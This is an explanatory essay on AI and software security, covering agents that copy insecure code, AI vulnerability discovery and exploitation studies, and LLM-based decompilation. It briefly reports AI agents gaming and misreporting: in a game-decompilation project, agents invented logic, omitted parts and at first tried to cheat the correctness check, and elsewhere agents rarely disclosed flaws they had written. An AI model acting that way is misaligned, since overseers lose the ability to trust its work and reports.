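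Instructions changed how strongly the agents followed their surroundings:

- Asking them to match the project's style made things worse when the existing code was insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol's gap in the C and C++ tasks grew to 55 points.
- Warning them not to copy bugs narrowed the gap, but in the backend tasks it also reduced the benefit of good examples. The agents seem to have relied less on existing code of every kind.
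- A general reminder to follow good security practice raised GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with the secure example and only 68% with the insecure one.

Asking for a matching style is normal in professional work, so a sensible instruction can do harm in a project with old flaws.

When Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents whether the vulnerable code they had just written contained any bugs, the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases. They had rarely mentioned it without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in 11.8% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A separate review after the code is written therefore looks worthwhile, especially as models have become good at finding flaws. However, the researchers asked only about code they knew to be vulnerable, so the 69.9% figure doesn't show how often an agent would raise a false alarm about sound code.

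Once a project accepts flawed code, that code can serve as the example for more flawed code. Sun and colleagues warn that a single careless contribution might start such a chain. Their experiments cover only one step of the chain, and nobody has yet followed a real project through years of agents' work to see whether its security declines.

### Comparison with code that people write

Human programmers made all 105 of the mistakes behind SecureVibeBench, so judging AI-written code fairly requires comparing it with human code. The most direct comparison is in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026), in which 159 developers built a small web application with accounts and passwords, using the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version, or no AI. The groups did not differ significantly in security, but developers with more programming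 experience wrote more secure code. The study was designed to detect a medium-sized effect, so it could have missed a small one. The researchers also asked all participants to pay attention to security, which users tend to leave out of their requests.

Earlier experiments had conflicting results. Jost and colleagues report that Perry and colleagues found that people who had an assistant based on Codex wrote less secure code. Sandoval and colleagues found at most a 10% increase in security bugs among students. Asare and colleagues found that Copilot users did better than others on a harder problem and no differently on an easier one.

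Studies that compare the code itself cover far more programs but have trouble comparing equivalent ones. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, took 787,562 functions from public projects, had AI models rewrite each one from its description, and scanned the code for suspicious patterns. In Java, the scanner flagged 3.0% of the human functions and 6.1% to 19.6% of the AI versions, depending on the model. In Python, it flagged 5.6% of the human functions and 5.7% to 8.0% of the AI versions. In C, the human rate of 8.9% fell within the AI range of 6.7% to 9.4%. The AI versions in C had fewer potential buffer overflows, but most of the models produced more flaws of other kinds, such as letting outside text run as a command.

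The AI functions were only about half as long as the human ones, probably in part because they left out error handling and checks. But the human programmers knew the project they were writing for, while the models saw only a short description. Most of the models were also old, including GPT-3.5. In a later check, code from Claude Opus 4.8 triggered security findings on about a third of 600 tasks, but those tasks came from functions already known to cause problems.

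Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, possibly because people usually review and edit AI-written code before they keep it. They searched public projects for code that a comment attributed to an AI tool and compared it with older human code from the same projects. A scanner raised 10.04 alerts per thousand lines of AI code and 13.56 per thousand lines of human code. Many alerts in both groups were for harmless clutter such as unused code, and the rates of high-risk alerts were practically equal, at 0.514 for AI code and 0.52 for human code. Programmers who label their AI-written code may also be more careful than those who don't.

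*AI Code in the Wild* (2025), a study of real projects, attributes more than 75% of the vulnerabilities in its sample to people. This figure alone is weak evidence about whether people or AI write safer code, because people may also have written more than 75% of the code.

It is therefore fair to reply that people write insecure code too, and the evidence does not support a general claim that developers with an assistant write worse code than those without one. We can conclude much less from it about someone who hands a whole job to an agent and never reads the result. None of these comparisons tests the agents of late 2026 against human programmers on the same realistic tasks.

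### More flawed software to attack

An attacker can exploit any vulnerable program within reach, whoever wrote it, and the number of such programs depends on the amount of software as well as its quality. If agents help a company write three times as much code with a third fewer flaws per line, it still ends up with twice as many flaws. Veracode estimates that AI now writes about half of the new code in organisations that have adopted AI coding tools. Sun and colleagues cite a figure of 75% for Google, and say that people are reviewing a shrinking share of what agents write.

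Many flaws sit in programs that no outsider can reach or that protect nothing of value, so more flaws do not necessarily lead to more break-ins. But vulnerabilities are already a common way in. Veracode cites a 2026 report by Verizon, the US telecoms company, in which 31% of data breaches started with a vulnerability, more than started with stolen passwords.

Reliance on a few popular models may also produce the same mistake in many unrelated programs, so an attacker who understood it once could look for it elsewhere. The benchmarks only partly support this worry. Of the 450 LSCBench tasks, 252 were not secured by any of the six agents, which suggests shared weaknesses. But the agents often differed on the other 198, and only 19 tasks were secured by all six. A company could use these differences by having a second model review the first one's work.

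New software also increasingly comes from people who could not have written it themselves. A shop owner who made the order page from one sentence may be unable to recognise its flaw and have nobody to fix it. Attackers may not need much skill either. Exploiting a memory-safety flaw usually takes expertise, but misusing the order page only requires entering a different order number.

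## From a program to an explanation, and to its vulnerabilities

Anyone who knows what the order page is for can see the flaw by reading the short version. A tool that only detects crashes would miss it, because the page runs without errors. Frontier models can now read whole projects this way, and in 2026 they found vulnerabilities in open-source software much faster than its volunteers could fix them.

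### What reading code involves

Summarising a program is usually the easiest part, because names and comments tend to show what the program is for, and a model can put that into a sentence or two. A short summary may be all that a programmer new to a project needs.

Looking for vulnerabilities also means following data. The reader picks an outside input, such as the order number a customer types, and traces it through every function that receives it to see whether anything checks it before the program relies on it. An agent doing this often has to open many files. It often works out what the program would do without running it, so it can make mistakes by guessing what a function does from its name. VentureBeat reports that researchers at Meta reduced errors with a technique they call "semi-formal reasoning", which requires the agent to write down its premises and trace specific paths through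 the code before it answers.

The reader must then compare what the program does with what its authors meant. The code itself rarely settles what they meant, so the evidence has to come from names, comments, manuals, tests and common sense. Here is a small function from the same shop:

```
# Customers may cancel their own orders until the order ships.
def may_cancel(customer, order):
    return order.customer == customer or not order.shipped
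```

The comment requires two things at once, but the code accepts either one because it has "or" where it needs "and".

| Whose order, and has it shipped? | May the customer cancel, by the comment? | By the code? |
|---|---|---|
| Their own, not shipped | Yes | Yes |
| Their own, shipped | No | Yes |
| Somebody else's, not shipped | No | Yes |
| Somebody else's, shipped | No | No |

The owner will probably test the first case, which works. The summary "Checks whether a customer may cancel an order" fits both the faulty function and a correct one, so it doesn't reveal the error. A compiler ignores comments, so it can't detect the mismatch between the code and its comment either. A language model has learned to predict code from the comments above it, which gives it a basis for detecting that "or" is out of place.

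When the code and the comment don't match, either could be wrong. The shop may have begun to accept cancellations after shipping without anyone updating the comment. But no sensible shop lets strangers cancel each other's orders, so the third row is a vulnerability regardless of the comment.

### Flaws that never cause a crash

Security researchers have long used fuzzers, programs that run other software on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs and detect crashes. A crash is a fault in almost any program, so a fuzzer can find faults without a description of what the software is for. But it would never report `may_cancel`, which always returns yes or no and doesn't crash.

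Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how a program should work. To test how well models find these bugs, the researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the unrepaired code of four open-source projects containing 21 known logic bugs. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, reports that in one condition the model had only the code and had to infer the rule that each bug broke, while in the other the researchers told it the rule. A bug counted as found if the model supplied an input on which the faulty and repaired versions gave different results.

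| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reviews the code | 11 | 20 |
| The model argues informally that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution, which analyses many possible inputs at once | 0 | 13, of which the tool confirmed 2 |

The model could evidently find almost all of these bugs by reading, and the main thing it lacked was the rule. The number of bugs is small, and the model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, so a few successes may be partly luck. But newer models are better at inferring the rules. Working from the code alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. In separate work, the team found previously unknown bugs in macOS, the Rust compiler and part of Linux.

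In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent read a Python module's code and documentation, write down rules that its results should always follow, and generate inputs to look for exceptions. A person can then check a suspected bug by rerunning the test.

Criminals can also use a model's ability to infer what code is meant to do. In 2026 Google caught a criminal group preparing a large attack with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* calls it the first such exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. According to The Next Web, the software's login checks contained built-in exceptions that contradicted their purpose, and ordinary scanners miss this category of flaw. Its claim that language models do not miss such flaws is too strong, since Mythos 5 missed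 ten of the 21 bugs above when it had only the code.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year competition to test whether software could find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems ran for about 143 hours on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. Systems earned points for inputs that triggered a flaw, and three times as many for a patch.

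Together the teams found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The rates in the semifinal a year earlier were 37% and 25%. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and a task cost about $152. The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counts 18 of these, while Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, count 25.

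Zhang and colleagues also tested how many of the 63 flaws an ordinary fuzzer could find. In their laboratory, it found 30 of the 40 in C programs but only four of the 23 in Java programs, 34 in all. The teams found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, which the researchers attribute mainly to language models. Some of these could be triggered only by input in a complicated format, such as a PDF with a form inside, which random variation hardly ever produces. A model can learn the format by reading the code that handles it. In 15 of the 22 cases, the system also knew which recent change to examine, which greatly narrowed the search.

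The repairs were less reliable than the headline suggests. Zhang and colleagues gave two patching agents, both running on the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an input that triggered each flaw. A patch passed if the program still compiled, the input no longer caused a problem and the project's own tests succeeded. Two reviewers then read the passing patches and found 20 of 53 wrong for one agent and 26 of 57 for the other. Some of the wrong patches hid the crash without removing its cause. Another stopped an image program from crashing but made it produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, which no test checked. In the contest itself, the share of correct patches ranged from 23% to 100% among the five teams for which the paper gives a figure.

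The winner, Team Atlanta, also owed much of its lead to a system that kept running while others broke down. Cybersecurity Dive reports that DARPA later paid finalists to try their systems on important real-world software, and that the systems had found 83 vulnerabilities there by March 2026.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and gave access only to about 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) attribute the model's skill at security to general improvements in coding and reasoning, which they say help with both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities. Its early finds included a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg (Schneier on Security,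 *Mythos and Cybersecurity*).

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. In wolfSSL, a cryptography library used on billions of devices, the model found a flaw that would have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website, and the library's developers have since patched it.

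Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills, and Epoch AI warns against conflating them. Anthropic tested exploitation on 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs programs inside web pages. Each model had five attempts per flaw. Mythos Preview produced a working exploit in 181 of the 250 attempts, and Opus 4.6 in two. The result is narrow, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, because every attempt began with a crash already found and the test version of Firefox lacked the browser's outer layers of protection. Anthropic also designed and ran the test.

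XBOW, an outside security company, tested Mythos Preview on live copies of web applications with known flaws. In this benchmark, a model succeeds only if it exploits a flaw. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models could read the source code. Ziegler calls Mythos Preview extremely powerful for auditing source code and "good, but less powerful" at validating exploits.

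Taking away the live site reduced the model's performance more than taking away the code, even though every flaw in the benchmark was visible in the code. XBOW sells tests of live websites, so it has a commercial interest in this finding, but the finding is plausible. Whether an attack works often depends on settings and on how separate components fit together, which the source code may not show. A browser engine in a laboratory is also a more predictable target than a live website, which probably explains part of the difference between XBOW's result and Anthropic's.

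XBOW also asked models to judge whether scripts were safe to run against a customer's site. Mythos Preview, the newer model, was right in 77.8% of cases, and Opus 4.6 in 81.2%. Mythos Preview tended to apply the rules literally, while Opus 4.6 followed their intent, so a model that reads code very well can evidently still misjudge what the person giving it instructions meant.

Other models soon narrowed the gap. By August, XBOW had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 missed 10% of flaws, compared with 40% for GPT-5, and that it did better without the source code than GPT-5 did with it. CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* reports that cheaper models, some with parameters that anyone can download, can now handle moderately complex hacking tasks that such models failed at six months earlier. Users can also afford to run these models many more times. The same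 article describes an Anthropic experiment on 15 open-source projects, in which agents that shared information found 266 vulnerabilities and agents that worked separately found 21. The agents that shared information also used more tokens (27 million, compared with 6.5 million), so sharing probably explains only part of the difference.

### False and overstated reports

A long list of possible flaws is of little use if most are false, because somebody must check each one. Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects had produced 23,019 candidates by May, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, examined 1,752 of those. They found that 90.6% were real vulnerabilities, but only 62.4% deserved the high or critical rating.

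More than 21,000 of the remaining candidates had not been checked by anyone outside Anthropic. Help Net Security notes that the checked ones were probably not a random sample, so the 90.6% figure may apply only to the best candidates.

The model's severity ratings were less accurate. Of 27 flaws that Mythos Preview rated and that were later rated independently, it had overstated the severity of 13 and understated that of one. Only one of the eight it rated critical kept that rating. For example, it rated a flaw in a program called Temporal Server as critical, but the program's maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. A reader of the source code could easily miss that, because it concerns how people run the software.

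Anthropic's newer scanning service for open-source projects leaves more of the checking to maintainers, and a much smaller share of its reports on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were confirmed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as vulnerabilities, accepted six as low severity and not yet judged nine. Only about a quarter of the judged reports were real vulnerabilities. This is one project, and a program that experts have already searched thoroughly may have few serious flaws left to find. Still, the contrast with 90.6% suggests that human screening before a report goes out matters a lot.

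The results also vary between runs. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the number of findings and their severity rankings differed by up to 30%, so a single clean scan is limited evidence that code is secure.

### Repair has become the slow part

By May, Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked the company to slow down. In November VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, with 217 of them marked as fixed. In two months, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. VulnCheck concluded that the programme was overwhelming maintainers with unimpressive findings.

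Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the critique with Anthropic's own figures and accepted only part of it. The ledger covers open-source software and leaves out the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. Those numbers are much larger. *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Project Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October. Birchler's *AI thinks different* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These are the companies' own counts, and outsiders can't inspect most of the flaws.

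VulnCheck also argues that the danger looks exaggerated, because attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities that it could attribute to Anthropic. But two in 442 isn't unusually low, since attackers exploit very few vulnerabilities of any kind. Google counted 141 exploited ones from January to August 2026, a period with tens of thousands of disclosures. We would also hope to see little exploitation when defenders find flaws first.

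Owners can repair their own code much faster, because they know what the software is supposed to do and don't have to persuade a volunteer to read a report. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers, those customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities.

### How patches help attackers

When a software maker releases a patch, it usually publishes an advisory listing the affected product and versions and the severity of the flaw. Users need this information to decide what to update first, but attackers also learn from it that a flaw exists and roughly where. For open-source software, the patch shows which lines changed, and a skilled reader can often infer from them what was wrong. Models are good at explaining code changes, so they may shorten this work.

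People who find flaws therefore try to give users a head start. By convention, they disclose a flaw after 90 days or about 45 days after a patch becomes available, whichever comes first. The delay helps only if users install the patch, and the change in the code may be visible the whole time.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026). Attackers exploited 141 vulnerabilities in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate was about two-thirds higher. Google attributes the rise to attackers quickly exploiting serious flaws rather than to a surge in zero-days. Its researchers think it "possible" that attackers find it easier to have AI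 analyse patches and advisories than to look for unknown flaws, but the counts alone can't confirm this.

AI may also be finding more dangerous flaws. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of the vulnerabilities Google identified as AI discoveries would let an attacker run code on a machine remotely. This may simply be because people point their models at software where such flaws are likely.

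*Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) cites an average time from patch to first exploitation of −7 days, a figure from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The negative number means that, on average, exploitation began a week before the patch was released. The average combines flaws exploited before a patch existed with flaws exploited afterwards. If attackers exploited one flaw 60 days before its patch and four others 2, 3, 6 and 14 days after theirs, the average would also be −7. The figure therefore shows that waiting for patches is not enough, but it doesn't show how quickly attackers learn from a patch, or how much of the change in timing is due to AI.

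### Who gains more

Defenders have some advantages. They can scan their code before anyone else sees it, and for private software they may be the only ones who can read it. They also know the rules the code is meant to follow, and in Anthropic's test this knowledge raised the number of logic bugs found from 11 to 20. Carlini and colleagues argue that past tools for finding flaws ended up helping defenders more than attackers. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) expects that in the long run companies will build such tools into ordinary programming and code will become harder to exploit than ever.

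Defenders can also use AI to prove that software has specific security properties, which has no equivalent in attack. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take experts years. Such proofs hold even for inputs that no attacker has thought of yet, but they cover only the properties that somebody stated. If nobody stated who may cancel an order, the proofs would not reveal that the program fails to check this.

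Attackers need only one flaw. If a program has 20 flaws and its owner has a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, the chance of finding them all is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. An exploit also has to work only once, while a patch must remove the cause and leave everything else working on every customer's machine. Tools for finding flaws are no longer scarce. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), since September every user of Claude Fable 5.1 can have it look for vulnerabilities in source code, although its safeguards still block many other security tasks.

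If attackers' models mostly find flaws that defenders' models have already found, then scanning and repairing first protects well, and the leftover 5% matters less than the calculation implies. There is some evidence of overlap. VulnCheck counted about 1,650 findings marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger, and it had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to find the same flaw. A known but unfixed flaw is therefore more dangerous than it used to be, because the next person to find it may be an attacker.

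The balance therefore probably differs between kinds of software. A company that runs a web service can scan its code, repair it and protect all its customers with one update. A volunteer project may take months to work through its vulnerability reports, and then every organisation using the software has to install the new version. DeSouza expects a "critical window of risk" while the industry repairs its existing software. The risk will last longest for old equipment that nobody updates, where each newly published flaw gives attackers another way in.

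## From machine code back to source, and from one programming language to another

The models that found thousands of flaws in open-source projects could read the source code. Developers release most other software only as machine code, and malware analysts rarely get anything else. Analysts have to decompile such programs to read them.

Decompiling a program, like porting it to another language, leaves the original intact, so anyone can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results. How far to trust a clean-looking translation depends largely on how thoroughly someone has tested it against the original.

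### What a compiler throws away

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDecompiler*, give a small C function as an example. It makes a list of *n* numbers that begins with *n* and rises in steps of two, so an input of 3 gives 3, 5, 7. The commercial tool IDA Pro recovers something rather different from the machine code:

| In the source | In IDA Pro's version |
|---|---|
| An input named `n` | `a1` |
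| A list named `out` | `result` |
| Whole numbers, which C calls `int` | Four-byte blocks, labelled `_DWORD` |
| A counter that stops the loop after *n* numbers | No counter; the loop stops when the next value equals 3 × `a1` |

The last row results from optimisation. The final number in the list is always 3*n* − 2, so the next value would be 3*n*, and the compiler could drop the counter and test for that value instead. The program still does the same thing, but a reader has to work out why three times the input matters.

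Among other changes, compilers copy short functions into the places that use them, restructure loops and delete code that has no effect. Kohli and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK: Are LLMs Reliable at Source Code Recovery?* that many different source programs can end up as the same machine code. Nobody can therefore tell from the machine code alone which one the programmer wrote. The practical aim is a readable program that behaves like the original.

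### Rules and guesses

Classical decompilers, such as the US National Security Agency's Ghidra, work by fixed rules. They convert machine code into named instructions, and then into a notation that is the same for every kind of processor. Next they trace where each value comes from and where each jump leads. A jump back usually comes from a loop, and a jump that skips a few instructions usually comes from an "if". The decompiler infers each value's type from how the program uses it. The output is pseudo-C, which looks like C but often will not compile.

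When the tool can't determine something from its rules, it prints a placeholder. Ghidra labels a four-byte value of unknown type `undefined4` and names variables `uVar1`, `uVar2` and so on. The result is tedious to read, but at least the reader can see what the tool couldn't determine.

Some language models translate low-level instructions directly into C. Others rewrite the pseudo-C that a traditional decompiler produces, giving variables sensible names and replacing tangled jumps with ordinary loops.

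Both kinds of model have to guess details that the machine code doesn't contain, such as names. Suppose the pseudo-C refers to the four bytes that begin 40 bytes into a customer's record. Normal C would give that item a name. A model might choose `balance` because such records often include a balance, but nothing in the finished code marks the name as a guess.

Guesses about behaviour are more serious. In the example from Liu, Sun and colleagues, a model's first draft was tidy and compiled, but it returned 3, 7, 9 instead of 3, 5, 7, making every number after the first two too high. When the researchers showed the model the failed test, it corrected the formula.

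### Results on 45,000 samples

In October, Kohli and colleagues published the broadest comparison of these systems. They compiled 500 C functions into 45,000 samples, covering nine kinds of processor and five levels of optimisation, with and without the names that some machine code retains. A recovered function counted as correct if it compiled, accepted the same inputs as the original and passed its tests.

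| System | Starting point | Correct functions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent4Decompile | Pseudo-C | 58% |
| FidelityGPT | Pseudo-C | 35% |
| SK2Decompile | Pseudo-C | 33% |
| LLM4Decompile | Pseudo-C | 26% |
| DeGPT | Pseudo-C | 25% |
| SCCDEC | Low-level instructions | 7% |
| LLM4Decompile | Low-level instructions | 5% |
| Nova | Low-level instructions | 3% |

Starting from pseudo-C made a large difference, even for the same system. Ghidra's pseudo-C looks much the same whichever processor the program was made for, while a model trained on one processor's instructions does poorly on another's. All the systems did worse on heavily optimised code and on the small processors common in connected devices, where even Agent4Decompile got only 41% right.

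Agent4Decompile compiles, runs and repairs its drafts. In a test of compiler messages alone, a 31-billion-parameter version of Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 tried to decompile 50 functions, each compiled at two levels of optimisation. It recovered 47% correctly in one pass and 59% after one round of compiler messages. Many drafts evidently had the right logic and failed only because a small error stopped them from compiling, so the messages helped even though a compiler can't check whether a program does what it should. The repairs made the code harder to read. A second pass in which a model reviewed the code without a compiler made it more readable but raised the number of correct functions by much less than the compiler messages did.

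The results were far worse when the original program was not in C. These figures include the round of compiler messages:

| Original language | Correct when recovered in that language | Correct when recovered as C |
|---|---|---|
| C++ | 12% | 27% |
| Fortran | 11% | 29% |
| Ada | 1% | 13% |
| Rust | 1% | 10% |

Nearly all the recovered C++ and Rust functions compiled, but the test program could not call most of them because they declared the wrong inputs or outputs. Models did better when they wrote C instead of the original language, perhaps partly because Ghidra's output is C-like whatever the original language was. The exception was Go programs, for which models scored 16% when they wrote Go and less when they wrote C.

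Frontier models would probably score higher on all of this. Every system in the comparison that relied on a general-purpose model used the same Gemma 4 model, and moving up to it from a 12-billion-parameter version had raised the number of correct functions by 37%.

### Code that builds but behaves differently

A handful of tests can make a decompiler look better than it is. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (Liu, Raff and Micinski, 2026) therefore introduces a stricter check called Decompile-Diverge. The check runs a fuzzer on the original function to collect varied inputs that reach as much of its code as possible. It then runs the recovered function on the same inputs and records a divergence if the two functions ever differ in what they return or what they write to the program's shared data.

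One example, `decode6`, converts a cell's number into its position in a grid. The function divides the grid into bands six columns wide, and the remaining columns form a last band. In a grid of 16 columns and 8 rows, both counted from 0, the first two bands have 6 × 8 = 48 cells each, numbered 0 to 95, and the last band is four columns wide. Cells 96 to 99 fill row 7 of the last band, and the numbering continues in row 6, so cell 100 is at column 12, row 6.

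SK2Decompile's version used one variable for both the normal band width and the width of the current band. In the last band, the variable changes from 6 to 4, which spoils two later steps:

| Step for cell 100 | Original | SK2Decompile |
|---|---|---|
| First column of the last band | 2 × 6 = 12 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Cells before the last band | 2 × 8 × 6 = 96 | 2 × 8 × 4 = 64 |
| Cells to count into the band | 100 − 96 = 4 | 100 − 64 = 36 |
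| Row | 7 − 4/4 = 6 | 7 − 36/4 = −2 |

The result is column 8, row −2, which is outside the grid. The function came with ten tests, and SK2Decompile's version passed them all because none used a cell in the last band. It was wrong on 30 of the fuzzer's 100 inputs.

LLM4Decompile's version also passed the ten tests, but was wrong on 34 of the 100 inputs. It had replaced a division with a multiplication. The two are equivalent in algebra, but on a computer the product can exceed the largest number a variable can hold, as it did for a grid ten billion columns wide. Ordinary users don't need a grid that wide, but attackers deliberately try extreme values. The output of Ghidra and of Hex-Rays, IDA Pro's decompiler, was unattractive but right on all 100 inputs.

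Liu, Raff and Micinski then tested 291 functions from real projects on GitHub:

| Tool | Functions that built | Functions that matched on every input |
|---|---|---|
| Ghidra alone | 75% | 74% |
| LLM4Decompile, rewriting Ghidra's output | 90% | 62% |
| DeGPT with a Qwen model, rewriting Ghidra's output | 74% | 69% |
| Hex-Rays alone | 81% | 78% |
| GLM-5.2, rewriting Hex-Rays' output | 80% | 71% |
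| GLM-5.2, reading the instructions directly | 41% | 28% |

LLM4Decompile clearly improved on Ghidra by the usual measure, whether the code builds. But of the functions that built, just over two-thirds of LLM4Decompile's behaved correctly, compared with nearly all of Ghidra's. The rewriting gained 42 matches that Ghidra had missed and lost 77 that Ghidra had.

The researchers also tried 287 functions with publicly known vulnerabilities, each with an input that makes the original crash. LLM4Decompile's output built successfully for 183 of them, and in 25 of those the input no longer caused a crash. This never happened with Ghidra's own output. A single wrong guess by the model can remove the crash. If a program reserves forty characters for a name and the model writes four hundred, the recovered program will accept a long name without crashing. An analyst who examined only the recovered code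 might declare the product safe, even though the machine code on customers' computers still had the flaw.

Recovered functions that contained an invented type, data field or function call diverged much more often than the others (53% against 20% on the GitHub code). Hard functions may lead to both inventions and errors, so this doesn't prove that one causes the other. DeGPT made small edits to Ghidra's output, kept most of the placeholders and introduced few errors of its own.

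Training may be part of the problem. LLM4Decompile learned to predict the original source one token at a time, and SK2Decompile was rewarded for code that compiled and names that resembled the originals. Neither method measures whether the program behaves correctly on new inputs. Liu, Sun and colleagues did reward AutoDecompiler for passing tests, and on short exercises it beat earlier specialised models of the same size. But on the GitHub functions, only 7% of its output built and 2% matched. The newer, general-purpose GLM-5.2 did far better from the same instructions without special training in decompilation. Liu, Raff and Micinski did not test the leading closed models, so the exact error rates are weak evidence of how those models perform.

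### Rebuilding commercial games

Hobbyists who reconstruct old video games often use a stricter standard. In a "matching" decompilation, the new source code, built with the original compiler and settings, must produce the same bytes as the published game. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that this suits AI agents because they can run the check repeatedly without a person grading their work. The check is also better than any set of tests, since identical machine code does the same thing on every input.

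*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes a project that began without an automatic check. In a month, four agents decompiled about 80% of a popular shooting game. The game started, showed its menu and loaded maps. The code was very readable, but much of it was wrong. The agents had invented some of the logic and left out parts that seemed unnecessary. They had also replaced simple memory reads with lookups that took orders of magnitude longer. One of the four reviewed the others' work, but it tended to accept whatever excuse they had written in a comment.

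Heumann decided that the team had never properly defined "correct", and added an automatic check that compared each function with the original. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* (2026) identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* from 2009 and reports that the agents at first tried to cheat the check. By October the rebuilt source contained 99% of the game's functions, and 83% matched the original byte for byte. The functions that didn't match may still be correct, because machine code with different bytes can do the same thing.

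The project took three months and, by Heumann's estimate, used 600 to 700 billion tokens. Heumann put the cost at about €1,200 with subscriptions. A second estimate, of at least $200,000, presumably reflects the price of buying the tokens individually.

AI is only partly responsible for the wave of rebuilt games. According to TechSpot, volunteers had spent five or six years on many of them before AI finished the remaining work, and the tools for comparing code had also matured. A byte-for-byte match doesn't guarantee good source code. In 2025, Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quoted a hobbyist who thought a good match should also look like something a programmer of the period might have written.

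Still, the work has become so much easier that decomp.dev, a site where volunteers tracked their progress, announced on October 15 that it was closing. The site's administrator, quoted in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026), said that a moderately sized game used to take several contributors years to decompile. The administrator said recent models such as GPT-6 Astra were much better at following complex directions and writing natural code, but complained about people who rushed out "half-baked, barely-functional" versions of games that others were still carefully decompiling.

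### Less protection from keeping source secret

People can work out what a program does without its source code, but this has taken a lot of work. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that the work required is falling drastically, and cites OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a set of challenges based on compiled private programs. GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0% of them in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. Three extra attempts helped Sol relatively little, so it evidently failed many of the challenges almost every time.

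A company that sells closed-source software can therefore rely less on withholding its source code to keep outsiders from finding vulnerabilities. Its patches also become easier to interpret, because anyone with the software from before and after a patch can decompile the parts that changed, which used to take a specialist.

Defenders can use the same ability to examine a supplier's program without asking for its source, maintain old software whose source has been lost, and find out more quickly what a piece of malware does. It is less clear how much faster malware analysis has become, because malware authors often scramble their programs to defeat decompilers, and neither Kohli and colleagues nor Liu, Raff and Micinski tested deliberately scrambled code.

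Mistakes in decompiled code probably hurt defenders more than attackers. An attacker who finds a promising flaw in the recovered source can try it on a copy of the original program, and loses only some time if the flaw isn't real. A defender who wants to know that a program has no serious flaws, or that a piece of malware has no hidden function, cannot confirm that so easily. The worst result for that defender is clean code that leaves out a vulnerability in the original program, and the visible placeholders in a classical tool's output are useful warnings. It is sensible to use the model's version for orientation, then check the classical output or the running program before drawing a conclusion.

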